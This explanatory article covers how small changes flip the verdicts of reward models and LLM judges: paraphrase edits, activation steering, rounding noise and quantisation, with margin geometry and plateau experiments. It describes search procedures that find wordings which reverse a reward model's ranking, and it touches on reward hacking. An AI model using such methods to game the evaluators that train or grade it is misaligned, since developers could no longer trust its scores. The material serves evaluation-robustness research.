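# How easily small changes in a model's internal features reverse its evaluations

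## What is an evaluation inside a network, and what counts as a small change to it?

An evaluator is a trained model, or part of one, that rates or ranks something. Companies and researchers use evaluators to pick the best of a chatbot's candidate answers, train chatbots to give answers people like, mark benchmark results and rate positions in games. The rating comes at the end of a long internal calculation, and sometimes it *flips*, meaning that it reverses although nothing relevant to quality has changed.

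*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which a user writes that getting drunk makes them feel much better. One answer notes that alcohol seems to be a way of handling stress and suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The other expresses gladness that the user enjoys drinking and asks how they feel without it. A reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to give an answer a single number called its *score*, scored the first answer higher. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then reworded both answers. "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" became "it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding", and the other changes were similar. Each answer still gave the same advice, but the reward model now scored the second one higher.

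This wording is a worst case because a search procedure found it. The procedure measured which words the score difference depended on most, had GPT-4o rewrite them, and repeated these steps up to fifteen times until the order reversed. But *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where changing only a few words was enough to reverse the order, in a reward model that was then among the best on RewardBench, a standard test made of prompts with a better and a worse answer.

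### Where the score comes from

Most evaluators of text are transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called the *activation*, for each token at each layer. In a model of moderate size, this vector has a few thousand entries.

A reward model usually ends in a linear head. The head takes the activation h of the last token at the last layer and computes

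score = w · h + b

where w is a learned vector and b a learned constant. However much computation came before, the evaluation ends as a measurement of how far h extends along the single direction w. The *margin* between two answers is the difference of their scores, w · (h_A − h_B).

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or to choose the better of two. It has no special head and, like any language model, produces one number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. If the prompt labels the two answers A and B, the margin is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Wu and colleagues evaluated three judges by the probabilities of those two tokens, and seven reward models by their scores. A reward model processes each answer separately, but a judge choosing between two answers processes both in one text, so swapping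 their order may change the verdict (a *position flip*).

Value networks rate a position in a game, or an unfinished piece of text during training, by predicting the outcome. A value head, a small stack of layers on top of the network's internal vectors, produces the rating, which game programs often scale to between −1 for a sure loss and 1 for a sure win. A chat model can also give an evaluation in words, for instance when a user asks whether an act is wrong. If the answer comes first, a researcher can compute a margin between the logits of "yes" and "no". If the model writes out its reasoning first, the verdict depends on every token it has written.

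### From margin to verdict

Reward models commonly learn from choices between two answers. The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any margin into a probability. A margin of 0.1 gives 0.525, a margin of 1 gives 0.731 and a margin of 3 gives 0.953. Training adjusts the network so that the answers people chose get a high probability under this formula. (For an LLM judge the same arithmetic holds: if only "A" and "B" count as replies, the probability of "A" is σ of the logit margin.)

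The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a 7 from one reward model is not on the same scale as a 7 from another. The formula does not apply to reward models that developers train to reproduce numerical marks, as Wu and colleagues did.

The *verdict* is the discrete result, such as "A is better", and it discards most of the information in the margin. A margin of 0.1 gives the same verdict as a margin of 3. If a disturbance lowers the margin by 0.2, a margin of 0.1 falls to −0.1 and the verdict flips, though the implied probability only drops from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. A margin of 3 falls to 2.8, the probability drops from 95.3 to 94.3 per cent, and the verdict stays the same. A flip on a near-tie is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is poor, and a count of flips means little without the margins.

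Counting only flips is also a mistake, because it overlooks changes in the scores. Wu and colleagues found that some edits barely lowered a reward model's accuracy but drastically changed its raw scores, which may matter when the scores are used for further training.

### Naming what moves inside

A transformer's layers do not overwrite the activation. Each layer adds its output to it:

h_next = h + F(Norm(h))

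Here F is the layer's own computation, and Norm rescales the vector before the layer uses it. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes the update in this form, but it uses "activation" only for a single entry of the vector, while work on steering and probing usually uses the word for the whole vector. In a Llama-type block, five weight matrices read from the stream and two write to it (*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). A disturbance at an early layer therefore stays in the sum, where every later layer can read it, unless one of them cancels it.

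A *feature* is a property that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space rather than a single entry of the activation vector, because single entries have no fixed meaning. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) restates the known result behind this, that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match gives an identical network. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) estimates a direction for gender by averaging the difference in activations over at least thirty matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Researchers commonly assume that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The directions then overlap slightly, so changing an activation along one also changes it along others.

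The same pair of sentences serves to explain the remaining tools.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, here whether the sentence contains "he" or "she". The simplest probe computes w · h + b and checks the sign, so it is an evaluator with the same structure as a reward model's head.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_d z + b_d. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of z, so most entries of z are zero for any given token. Nobody chooses in advance what each dictionary entry represents. After training, one might be active on "she" but not on "he". The SAEs in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* have 16,384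 dictionary entries.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to an activation while the network runs. *Angular Steering* (2025) writes this as h' = h + αd, where h is the activation, d is the direction and α is the strength. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered along their gender direction from a neutral prompt, the model's continuations became feminine-coded. They caution that an intelligible effect does not prove that the network itself uses the steered direction as a feature.

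*Patching* replaces an activation with the one recorded on another input. For example, a researcher runs the network on "She ran home", stores the activation of "home" at some layer, and inserts it at the same place while the network processes "He ran home". If the network then continues the text as if it were about a woman, that activation carried the information about gender.

### Three sources of internal change

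Activations can change because someone edited the input, because someone edited the activations directly, or because the arithmetic was inexact, and a reversed evaluation supports a different claim in each case.

Editing the input changes the activations of the edited token and of the tokens after it, since later tokens draw on earlier ones. The experimenter chooses the words and can't directly control how the activations change. A flip caused by such an edit can happen in ordinary use, but it doesn't by itself show which internal change caused it. Editing an activation directly, by steering or patching, gives full control over the direction and size of the change, but may produce a vector that no text would. A flip produced this way shows that the direction matters to the evaluation, though it doesn't show whether any real input would move the activations that way.

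Numerical error can also change activations, without either kind of edit. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. On a graphics processor, that order depends on how many texts are handled at once (the batch size), so the same text can yield slightly different activations on two runs. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this in three language models. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size moved activations by roughly 1 per cent of their length. In float16, which keeps three more bits of precision, they moved about an eighth as far. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise finds that the predicted probability of the same token fluctuates several times more in bfloat16 than in float16.

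Whether a rounding error changes a result depends on the margin. On identical text, only 0.076 per cent of the probe verdicts in Khatri's experiments changed between runs. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 flipped 0.14 per cent of probe verdicts but 2.1 per cent of first generated tokens, because the top candidates among some hundred thousand tokens are often nearly tied. Once one token differs, the network continues from different text, so the rounding error has changed its input. By the twentieth generated token, probe verdicts differed in 12.9 per cent of the cases where the texts had diverged and in 0.15 per cent of the cases where they had not. A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict seems vulnerable to the same effect, although these experiments tested probes.

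*Quantisation* is a coarser, deliberate form of numerical error. It converts a trained model's weights to lower-precision numbers to reduce memory use and cost (*The Illusion of Equivalency*, 2026). In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale (2026) quantised eight reward models and three LLM judges to 4 bits, which changed between 1.1 and 12.3 per cent of pairwise verdicts on RewardBench. Accuracy moved by as little as 0.03 points because new errors and new corrections cancelled out. Scores can also shift well before verdicts do. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), quantisation moved the yes–no margin of a model that answers questions about images, but only 265 of 9,000 answers changed.

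### Four yardsticks for "small"

Whether a change of length 5 is small depends on the length of the activation. Researchers usually divide the change's length by the activation's *norm*, its length as a vector, and report the result as a share. Khatri's figure of 1 per cent is calculated this way. However, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a few very large entries can dominate the norm while staying nearly constant from one input to the next. A change that is 1 per cent of the whole activation may then be a much larger share of the part that distinguishes one text from another.

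An angle avoids comparing raw lengths. Norms cluster tightly across inputs, according to the same paper, so activations differ mainly in direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accordingly perturb an activation a by turning it through an angle α towards a chosen direction, at constant norm:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

where d has length 1 and stands at right angles to a. The two measures convert easily. A turn of 10 degrees displaces the activation by 17 per cent of its norm, and a 1 per cent disturbance turns it by at most 0.6 degrees. One might object that angles are an accident of how the network stores its numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) answers that they would be arbitrary if one could stretch or shear the residual stream without changing the output, but that a standard normalisation step (RMSNorm) allows only rotation and uniform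 scaling, which preserve angles. Even a sizeable angle can have little effect, because activations tend to sit on an *activation plateau*, a neighbourhood in which small changes barely alter later layers.

To tell from either number whether the movement is large for the network, we need to compare it with the distance between the activations for two natural inputs. In an early layer, Khatri found that activations from two runs on the same token were about 0.003 of the norm apart, while activations for different tokens were about 1 norm apart. Rounding noise there is about three hundred times smaller than the difference between two words. The choice of inputs matters, because two paraphrases of one answer are a stricter standard than two unrelated words.

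The last test of whether a change is small is applied outside the network, and asks whether a human reader would take the two texts to mean the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* counts an edit as small if people would rank the two answers the same way before and after it, and calls the reward model unstable if its own ranking reverses. For several of their automatic edits, Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7, as measured by a separate language-processing model, and they also looked through examples by hand. They concede that these checks are not a strict guarantee. Even a harmless edit can justify a lower score, since stray quotation marks around an answer, for example, make it slightly worse written. They therefore mostly apply the same kind of edit to both answers and check only whether the ranking stays the same.

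A change can be very small by one measure and large by another. Replacing a Latin "e" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is invisible to a reader but gives the network different tokens. Adding "not" to a sentence changes it by only one word but reverses its meaning.

### Sensitivity an evaluator needs

An evaluator should change its verdict when a small edit makes an answer wrong, but not when the edit leaves the answer's quality unchanged. For example, two answers to the question of which US state produces the most peaches can differ in one word, "California" or "Georgia", and the evaluator must tell them apart. An evaluator that never changed its verdict would be perfectly stable but useless, so Wu and colleagues report accuracy alongside stability. They note that other researchers test whether scores respond to edits that do alter the meaning.

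The distinction is harder to draw inside the network. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* compares the two answers in a pair feature by feature and calls a feature *unstable* if that difference shifts strongly, on average, under edits that preserve meaning. A *stable* feature keeps its difference, either because it tracks quality or because it was irrelevant throughout. The definition depends on how features react to a particular set of edits, so an unstable feature can still help to recognise good answers in ordinary text. The paper suggests that paraphrasing in particular shifts features closely entangled with legitimate meaning. Where it does, removing the harmful sensitivity also removes some useful sensitivity.

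## How far must the features move before the verdict flips?

At the last layer of a reward model, where the margin is m = w · (h_A − h_B), this question has an exact answer. Suppose the model prefers A, and an experimenter adds a vector δ to A's activation. The margin becomes m + w · δ. Since w · δ equals ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a δ of given length lowers the margin most when it points directly against w. The shortest change that closes the gap is

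δ = −(m / ‖w‖²) w, which has length m / ‖w‖

and anything slightly longer flips the verdict. If both activations may move, the cheapest way is to lower A's score and raise B's by m/2 each. Each activation then moves m / (2‖w‖), and the joint length (the square root of the summed squares) is m / (√2 ‖w‖), about 71 per cent of the one-sided length.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derived the one-sided formula for image classifiers, together with a version for several outputs that fits an LLM judge. A judge's logit for a token is the product of the last activation with a vector u belonging to that token. The distance to a flip between "A" and "B" is therefore

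|logit A − logit B| / ‖u_A − u_B‖

A single activation produces both logits, so there is no two-sided version here. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 has nine other verdicts it could flip to, and its distance to a flip is the smallest of nine such fractions. The closest verdict may not be the second most probable mark, because if the vectors for "7" and "8" are almost identical, the activation must move far to close even a small margin between their logits.

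The formula applies to any linear reading of an activation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a detector of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails, and calls the distance the "latent robustness radius". The detector takes a vote across layers, so a disturbance has to push several readings over their thresholds at once. The distance is therefore at least as large as it would be for the weakest layer alone.

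### An invented example

In a made-up example with simple numbers, a reward model has 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 100, a head of length ‖w‖ = 0.5 and a margin of 1. The distance to a flip is 1 / 0.5 = 2, or 2 per cent of the activation's length. If both activations move, each needs to move by only 1.

A shift of the same length in a random direction barely changes the score. In d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically extends about 1/√d along any fixed direction, which here is 1/64. A random shift of length 2 therefore moves the score by about 2 × 0.5 / 64 ≈ 0.016. To move it by 1, the shift would typically need a length of about 128, which is longer than the activation itself. Even at that length, half of random shifts would widen the margin, and only about one in six would lower it by the 1 or more needed to flip the verdict.

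This helps explain why rounding errors flip so few verdicts. The bfloat16 noise that Khatri measured, about 1 per cent of the norm, would have length 1 in this example. It would halve the margin if it were aimed along w, but would change the score by 0.008 in a random direction. Real rounding errors aren't perfectly random, so 0.008 is only a rough guide.

### Comparison with the gap between two answers

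Moving A's activation all the way to B's would bring the margin to zero, so the distance to a flip is never longer than ‖h_A − h_B‖. The exact relation is

(m / ‖w‖) / ‖h_A − h_B‖ = cos φ

where φ is the angle between w and the difference h_A − h_B. If the two activations in the example lie 20 apart, the cosine is 0.1, and a movement one tenth as long as the gap flips the verdict.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares these gaps across the categories of RewardBench. Pairs that test reasoning lie closest together at the final layer, while safety and chat pairs are much farther apart. A reasoning pair may consist of two nearly identical programs, one with a logical error, whereas a safety pair may contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. Reasoning pairs therefore have the lowest upper bound on the distance to a flip. Training does little to correct this because,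 under the Bradley–Terry formula, the update to the head has size (1 − σ(m)) × ‖h_A − h_B‖, where A is the answer people chose. A close pair thus produces only a weak correction, even when the model ranks it wrongly.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured this cosine in eight reward models with linear heads. GPT-5-mini rewrote good answers to questions on law, policy and compliance, introducing one flaw into each, such as a missing caveat or an unsupported appeal to authority, but keeping the length and structure. For the pairs in which a reward model wrongly preferred the flawed answer, the researchers averaged the change in the final activation within each type of flaw and calculated the cosine between that average and w. The mean cosine was 0.24, with model averages from 0.10 to 0.52. When they used all pairs, including those the models ranked correctly, it was −0.05.

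The positive sign of the first figure follows from the selection, since these are the pairs in which the flaw raised the score. Its size is more informative. It is about fifteen times what a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would give, yet most of the movement between the two answers still has no effect on the score. Averaging probably inflates the figure too, because parts of the change that differ from pair to pair cancel out. For a typical pair of this kind, then, a movement along w of a quarter of the gap or less should reverse the verdict. (Here that would correct a mistake, as the edits did make the answers worse.)

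The head can also change while the activations stay fixed, for instance when someone quantises or retrains it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the smallest change to w that moves an answer's score across its group's average. For a group of two, the size of that change is m / ‖h_A − h_B‖. As a share of ‖w‖ this is again cos φ, so a verdict that flips after a 10 per cent change to the head also flips after the activation moves by 10 per cent of the gap.

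### Earlier layers

At an earlier layer, the gradient g of the margin replaces w, because the remaining layers still process any change made there. Each entry of g is the rate at which the margin changes with the corresponding entry of the activation. The estimated distance is m / ‖g‖, and at the last layer g equals w.

The head also uses only the last token's activation, whereas at earlier layers every token's activation can influence the score. If the gradient has the same norm at each of 100 tokens, spreading the change over all of them cuts the Euclidean norm of the whole change to a tenth of what changing one token would need, and each token moves only a hundredth as far. A reported distance is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many tokens the experimenter changed.

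Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, shows how misleading w can be when applied to early layers. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used reward model with 32 layers, he first calculated how much each component's output adds to the score along w. He then replaced that output with the one from the rejected answer and recorded how much the score changed. For one pair of answers about helpfulness, the last feed-forward block made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing the output of the first one changed the score by 30.3. Over three pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26. The sample is small, and because the replacements were large changes, the experiment doesn't test the gradient formula itself.

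The gradient is accurate only for very small changes. It gives the slope at the current activation, but the slope changes as the activation moves because attention, normalisation and other functions in each layer are nonlinear. On an activation plateau, for example, the gradient is close to zero, so the estimated distance m / ‖g‖ is very large, even though the score may start to change quickly just beyond the plateau's edge.

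*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives some evidence that a judge's rating responds nonlinearly to changes in its activations. If the response were linear, random directions would raise the rating as often as they lowered it. But when the experimenters added random vectors as long as their steering vector, the rating fell in all 20 runs in which they transferred the vector from one task to another. Only the steering vector, computed from differences between activations, raised it. The random vectors seem to have damaged the computation rather than moved the activation along a scale from bad to good.

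DeepFool takes many steps because the margin's slope changes as the features move. At each step, it computes the gradient and moves to where the margin would be zero if the slope stayed constant, stopping when the verdict changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2 per cent to make sure it crosses the boundary. A shorter change might also flip the verdict, so the length it finds is only an upper limit on the true distance.

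Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed to change an image by an average of only 0.19 per cent of its length to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, classify it differently. Two small networks that recognise handwritten digits required changes of 11 and 20 per cent. A cruder method, which takes one step using only the signs of the gradient, needed 4.7 per cent on GoogLeNet, about 25 times as much, with the step size set so that 90 per cent of images were misclassified. The comparison shows that a weak search can make a network look far more robust than it is, although these classifiers are old and the changes were to inputs rather than internal features.

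### Lipschitz bounds

Searching for flips gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. A lower bound requires a limit on how fast the margin can change, such as a Lipschitz constant L. Moving the activation by a distance r then changes the margin by at most L × r, so if the current margin is m, the verdict cannot flip within a distance of m / L. For a linear head with weight vector w, L is ‖w‖ and this lower bound equals the exact distance.

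The usual bound on a deep network's sensitivity is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses this bound for networks that control an agent, and acknowledges that it can be loose. The bound assumes that every layer receives the change in exactly the direction that layer stretches most, which is unlikely to happen across dozens of layers in a row.

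The resulting numbers can be too extreme to be useful. Suppose a transformer has 32 layers, and each adds an output to the residual stream that changes no faster than the stream itself. Each layer can then at most double a disturbance, so the product of the layers' constants is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. With the invented head and margin from above, the guaranteed distance at the first layer is about 0.0000000005, far below rounding error. A large constant therefore doesn't show that an evaluator is fragile. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) makes the same point about networks that learn to imitate an expert.

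*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* also gives a local bound, which uses the slope at the actual input and a constant β for how quickly that slope can change. Applied to a margin, it guarantees the verdict up to the distance r at which

‖g‖ r + ½ β r² = m

If ‖g‖ is 0.5, m is 1 and β is 0.25, then r is about 1.46, while the estimate from the gradient alone is 2. This guarantee is much more useful, but it requires a β that is valid for the whole neighbourhood, which is hard to establish for a large transformer.

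### The effect of normalisation

Most current language models normalise the activation just before the head, and this changes the answer even at the last layer. RMSNorm, the usual method, divides h by ‖h‖/√d and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If we merge these weights into w, the score becomes

score = √d ‖w‖ cos θ + b

where θ is the angle between h and w. The length of h has dropped out. Doubling the activation leaves the score unchanged, and so does a small step along the activation in either direction. (LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect either.)

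A flip now requires cos θ to fall by m / (√d ‖w‖). In the invented example, √d ‖w‖ is 64 × 0.5 = 32, so the cosine has to fall by 1/32. If the activation starts roughly at right angles to w, it has to turn by 1.8 degrees. For an activation of length 100, that is a shift of about 3.1 instead of 2. An activation that starts closer to w needs a slightly larger turn, about 2 degrees if it starts 60 degrees from w, because the cosine changes more slowly at smaller angles.

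The same turn would need a shift of 13 if the activation's norm were 430, and a shift of 1.6 if it were 50. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), an experiment on moral reasoning, reports mean norms of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model quantised to 4 bits and about 50 in float16 models.

### Distances in real evaluators

No one seems to have published a measurement of the smallest activation change that flips the verdict of a reward model or an LLM judge. The closest available figures are in *reward-lens*, and they allow a rough estimate. Nadaf reports that the average size of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's margin on RewardBench pairs is 4.5 points for correctness, 5.2 for verbosity, 6.4 for helpfulness and 9.4 for safety. He also added vectors for six concepts, such as agreement and formality, to the last token's activation, by default at the final layer. One unit of the agreement vector raised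 the score by 1.0 point, and the score changed almost linearly over the range he tested, from −2 to 2 units.

For a linear head, the slope along a concept vector equals ‖w‖ times the cosine between that vector and w. Nadaf reports the slopes and the cosines, and the cosines lie between 0.25 and 0.34. Dividing each slope by its cosine gives 2.8 to 2.9 points per unit of length for all six concepts, which suggests that the linear formula works well. On that basis, an average correctness verdict would flip after a shift of about 1.6 units along w, and an average safety verdict after about 3.2. Along the agreement vector, the same flips would take about 4.5 and 9.4 units.

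These estimates start from average margins, and near-ties would flip after much smaller shifts. Nadaf's method of tracing the score through the layers also leaves out the final normalisation that the model applies, so the margins and slopes may not be on quite the same scale. He doesn't report the norm of the activation either, so we can't convert 1.6 units into an angle or a percentage. The straight response suggests that 2 units is small compared with the norm, because a shift that rotated the activation noticeably would have bent the curve.

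The second model he tested, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, has average margins of only 0.02 to 0.10, about a hundredth of Skywork's. But steering also changes its score far less, by at most 0.008 points per unit. A flip along the helpfulness vector, the most effective of the six, would take roughly 2.5 to 13 units if the response stayed linear, similar to the distances along Skywork's agreement vector. ArmoRM has no single w, because it combines nineteen separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The estimate along w therefore doesn't work for this model, and dividing slope by cosine gives anything from 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the concept.

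Even this rough calculation isn't possible yet for LLM judges. It requires the logit margin, ‖u_A − u_B‖, and the norm of the last activation. Anyone who can run an open-weight judge could record all three in a single pass. The logit margin may also help predict position flips.

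## Why do some directions matter so much more than others?

At the last layer of a reward model, only movement along w changes the score. A change made at an earlier layer passes through the layers in between, which can shrink it, enlarge it, or turn it towards or away from w. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from ordinary language models, where researchers pushed an activation in a chosen direction at an early layer and recorded what changed near the end of the network.

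### Flat regions with steep edges

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, compared pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For each prompt they recorded the activation of the last token after the first layer. Call these A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, but replaced A with the blend

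A + t (B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, this distance stayed almost flat as t increased, then jumped, then flattened again. It would have risen steadily if the network responded in proportion to the change. The logit difference between the two prompts' most likely next words ("quiet" and "a") followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space of activations divides into *stable regions*. Small changes barely affect the output within a region but have a large effect at its boundary. An activation plateau is the part of such a region that surrounds one activation.

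Training seems to create these regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book extracts, the curves were nearly straight in networks with random weights and became steeper during training. The researchers tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found steeper curves in larger models. When they made the replacement after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a jump.

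The regions also appear to be large. Qwen2-0.5B contains many *gates*, internal units that let a signal through or mostly block it, depending on the sign of their value. Between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer switched sign, while the output typically crossed only one boundary. So most of the switching has little effect on the output. Janiak and colleagues call this evidence indirect because they did not measure the size of any region.

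Their claim that regions follow meaning is weaker. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, which they took as a sign that both activations lie in one region. But they divided each curve by its own final value, so a straight line doesn't show whether the total change was small. The pairs with the gentlest curves consistently shared their last token. After only one layer, an activation probably still mostly reflects its own token, so some of these boundaries may separate one word from another. The researchers report that Google's Gemma models were a notable exception to the pattern.

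In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations in an early layer of GPT-2's smallest version in steps of 0.5. A typical activation there has length 56. When they moved an activation towards one from another text, the output changed fastest after 41 steps on average, or about 37 per cent of the typical length. When they moved it towards a random point with the same average statistics, this took 52 steps, or about 47 per cent. The targets were about equally far away in both cases, so the difference comes from the direction. Both distances are far larger than the rounding noise that Khatri measured in other models.

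The starting point matters as well. Giglemiani and colleagues also started from artificial activations, some random and others assembled from SAE dictionary entries, and found less pronounced plateaus around them. Plateaus are therefore much more typical of the regions where activations from real text lie than of activation space in general.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found the same in newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers moved an activation around a circle at constant norm and measured how fast the output changed at each angle. It changed slowly near a natural activation and fastest at around 90 degrees from it. When the circle passed through two natural activations, there was a band between them where the output changed quickly. There was no such band between artificial activations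 with matching averages and correlations. The artificial activations also behaved more like natural ones as they passed through further layers, which the researchers interpret as gradual error correction.

Crossing one of these bands can change what the model does. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two slow regions along a direction related to refusing requests, one containing the activations of refusals and the other those of ordinary answers. Moving the activation of only the first token of a response into the refusal region made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

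They also tested whether steering activations into a region works better than pushing them by a fixed amount. To make Llama 3.1 8B continue English text in Chinese, they chose a separate steering strength for each token, so that the activation landed where the output changed most slowly. On text from outside Wikipedia, the share of tokens that still came out in another script fell from 8.2 per cent with the best fixed strength to 6.6 per cent with the per-token strengths. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the regions play some part in the computation.

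### How privileged is a feature direction?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether feature directions are special at the edge of a plateau. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its norm constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They took the median over 30 short extracts to reduce the influence of any one text. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation at which the second-to-last layer's activation moves by more than a threshold.

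A small angle shows that a direction is sensitive, but the sensitive direction might itself be a blend of several features. The researchers therefore compared pairs of directions with their mixtures. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two directions at right angles, and let φ set the mixture, from 0 degrees (only the first direction) to 90 degrees (only the second). They fitted the angle α for each mixture with

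(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This curve is a *superellipse*, and the exponent p sets its shape. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, so once we rescale each direction by its own sensitivity, only the total size of the change matters, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. With a larger p, the curve bulges outwards and mixtures need a bigger turn. In the limit of large p it becomes a square, and the plateau breaks only when the change along one of the two directions is large enough by itself.

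For directions representing wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the fit gave p = 2.40. The full results for that model were:

| Type of direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (average difference between matched prompts) | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Most active SAE dictionary entries | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO (optimised for a large effect on later layers) | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
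| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The differences between random texts are the most demanding control, because the researchers built them like the contrastive directions but paired the texts arbitrarily. The evidence for the MELBO directions is weak, since the confidence interval for their mean starts at 2.01. For contrastive directions, the result also held at other layers and thresholds and in five more models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Yi, Mistral and Aya families. The means over all these variations lay between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions into random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

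### What an exponent of 2.4 amounts to

Suppose two directions are equally sensitive, so that α₁ = α₂. In an even mixture, φ is 45 degrees and both cos φ and sin φ equal 1/√2. The equation then gives

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2.4, this factor is 2^(1/12), or about 1.06. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 21.2. The factor is 1.05 at the median exponent of 2.3, and it cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41) whatever the exponent.

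A single feature direction's advantage over a mixture grows as the mixture includes more features. For an even mixture of k equally sensitive features at right angles to each other, the same calculation gives a factor of k^(1/2 − 1/p). With p = 2.4 and 4,096 features, a feature direction would be only twice as effective as the mixture, and even that figure extends the formula far beyond the pairs on which the researchers tested it. By comparison, the head in the previous section's invented example was 64 times more sensitive along w than in a typical random direction.

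These figures can differ so much because the plateau experiment counts movement of the later activation in any direction, while a score depends on movement in one particular direction. The fit also removes differences in sensitivity between the two pure directions by dividing each by its own angle, so even a very long, thin ellipse has p = 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity varied by up to about 70 times between directions when they measured the effect on next-token probabilities, so they abandoned a single threshold for all directions. The value of p therefore does little to explain why one direction has dozens of times the effect of another.

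The exponent is still evidence about how the network stores its features. With p = 2, the response is a quadratic function of the change, and in d dimensions such a function has at most d independent axes, so it can't respond more strongly to each of a much larger number of feature directions than to their mixtures. An exponent above 2 removes that restriction. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a small artificial network whose true features they knew, and obtained exponents between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, so a language model's true features may also have a higher exponent than the measured ones. Even at 3.4, a change along an even mixture of two features would need to be only about 15 per cent larger than a change along one feature to have the same effect.

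Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus may come from a general robustness that the network learned, or from a tendency to return activations to the region where natural ones lie, rather than from correction of individual features. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent p also found some that did not behave like features, so a high p is weak evidence that a direction is a feature.

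### Changes that begin in the text

All of these experiments edited activations directly and measured the effects on later activations, next tokens or refusals. None measured a reward model's score or an LLM judge's verdict. They also don't show how the effect of a change in wording propagates through the layers.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made six kinds of edit to Wikipedia text and compared the activations with the originals at every layer of GPT-2. Typing errors and random characters changed the activations most, while shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text changed them comparatively little. Part of this difference is an artefact, because a misspelt word often splits into more tokens, and the comparison then matches up different words. In a cleaner test, the researchers kept the edited positions fixed and replaced the tokens there either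 with random ones or with ones chosen, using the gradient, to make the text harder for the model to predict. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six models they tested, so the particular replacement matters as well as the number of edits.

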